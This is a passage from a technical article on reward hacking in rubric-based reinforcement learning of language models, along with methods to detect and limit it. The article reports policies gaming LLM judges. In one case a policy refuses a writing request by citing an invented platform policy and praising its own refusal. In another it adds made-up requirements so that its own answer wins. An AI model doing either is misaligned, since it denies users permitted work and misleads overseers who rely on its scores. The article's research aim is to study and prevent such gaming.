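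Models trained with reasoning judges also earned high scores from the large model, but the best-scoring one did so by cheating. When asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, it refused, claiming that the platform's policy forbids writing text. It then marked the response as finished, praised its own refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly this request. Liu, Yu and colleagues found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 examples they read.

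This policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, above Gemini 2.5 and close to OpenAI's o3. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them individually. A policy trained with a pairwise judge used a different trick. It added made-up requirements to the user's request, chosen so that its own answer met them and the competing answer did not.

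The result suggests a risk in rewarding refusals. A judge that relies on the policy's explanation instead of checking the document can reward a refusal based on an invented reason.

### Held-out judges and when to stop

A held-out judge, which grades answers only for evaluation, can reveal gaming during training. The clearest sign is that its scores fall while the training judge's scores keep rising. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount cannot explain these opposite trends, because a constant error does not change whether scores rise or fall.

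In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using GPT-4o-mini to provide the reward. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the Qwen3 model's answers to medical questions from outside the training data. Both graders' scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Claude costs about 20 times as much per token, so it is practical for periodic checks but expensive to use for the reward.

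The held-out judge should come from a different developer than the training judge. In the reasoning-judge experiments, the large model and GPT-4.1 were both OpenAI models, and the same trick worked on both. But a different developer does not guarantee different mistakes, so people should still read a few of the highest-scoring answers, which would have exposed the invented policies immediately.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable the same policy finds each answer y with and without the rubric:

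gap = average of [log P(y | question) − log P(y | question, rubric)], per token

If the average log-probability per token is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves toward zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. It kept narrowing until the end of training with the strong grader, but with the weak grader it stopped narrowing or widened again partway through, around the time the panel's scores peaked.

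The correlation between the gap and the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97 in the four main runs. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, the checkpoint with the smallest gap scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, while the one with the highest training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. However, the gap only measures progress toward what the rubric describes. It kept improving during the run with the strong grader, so it could not have revealed that the answers were becoming less relevant and less factually correct.

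### Planting a known bias

Monitoring tools are hard to test when nobody knows exactly when gaming began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL that adds a known flaw to the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features they tested were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. They tracked the ordinary judge's score separately, so they could see when the policy began to earn the bonus without improving its answers.

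A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model exploited the flaw in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started exploiting a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it. On medical questions, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and poor answers at first, and the model began exploiting them at step 68. It took until step 460 to begin exploiting self-praise, which was more common in poor answers.

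The self-praising medical model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus. A general benchmark does not always show such damage. In instruction-following training, self-praise lowered the IFBench score from 33.3 to 23.7 but raised the Arena-Hard score from 8.5 to 10.5.

Wang and colleagues then tested automatic detectors that saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and rewards, but not the planted bonus. The best detector was an agent that compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed and tested it with its own calculations. It estimated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. A developer could test their own monitoring by planting a similar bonus in a faithfulness reward, such as one for the irrelevant phrase "according to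 the document".

### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues make a rubric harder to game by leaving out a random part of it at each training step. The judge still grades every criterion, but the reward uses only the ones that remain:

r = Σ m · w · s / Σ m · w

Here, s is the judge's verdict on a criterion, w is its weight, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria always count. Within a step, all answers to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria so that GRPO can compare them fairly. An answer that is better on many criteria will usually still score above the others, but a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the score only when that criterion counts.

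The table shows the scores Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model on two sets of new questions, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria left out | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
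| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In both fields, the best checkpoint without dropout scored higher than the late average of either dropout run, so stopping at the right time matters more than dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower late score than using them all, as did POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ.

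Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, so a trick can keep earning reward when only one version is left out. Leaving out similar criteria together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, most of these results come from single runs. In the one setting with two ordinary dropout runs, the late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%. That difference is as large as any improvement from dropout in medicine, though the gains in science are more convincing.

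Dropout is risky for grounded answers because a training step that leaves out the faithfulness criterion does not penalize fabrication. A developer could keep that criterion at every step and apply dropout only to the others. Yang and colleagues mention this variation but did not test it.

### Repairing the judge

A developer who knows the flaw can design the reward to exclude it, as Authored-Sentence Credit does with copied and vacuous sentences. But the policy may then exploit another flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one worthless pattern, and the policy still exploited the judge in all four. When the rule blocked the pattern that had been exploited first, the policy began exploiting a different one only 10 to 20 steps later. A developer should therefore measure exposure again after each repair.

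Simplifying the judge's prompt may also help. Su replaced the original long, example-filled grading instructions with five lines asking whether the answer means the same as the reference. The new judge also chooses between two labels instead of three and no longer samples its verdicts at random. Many later runs have shown no reward hacking. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because reward hacking had occurred in only one of 16 runs with the original judge and several things changed at once.

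In the reasoning experiments, the large judge still gave high scores to answers with invented policies after Liu, Yu and colleagues added rules specifically against them to its prompt. The prompt had already warned against answers designed to manipulate the score.
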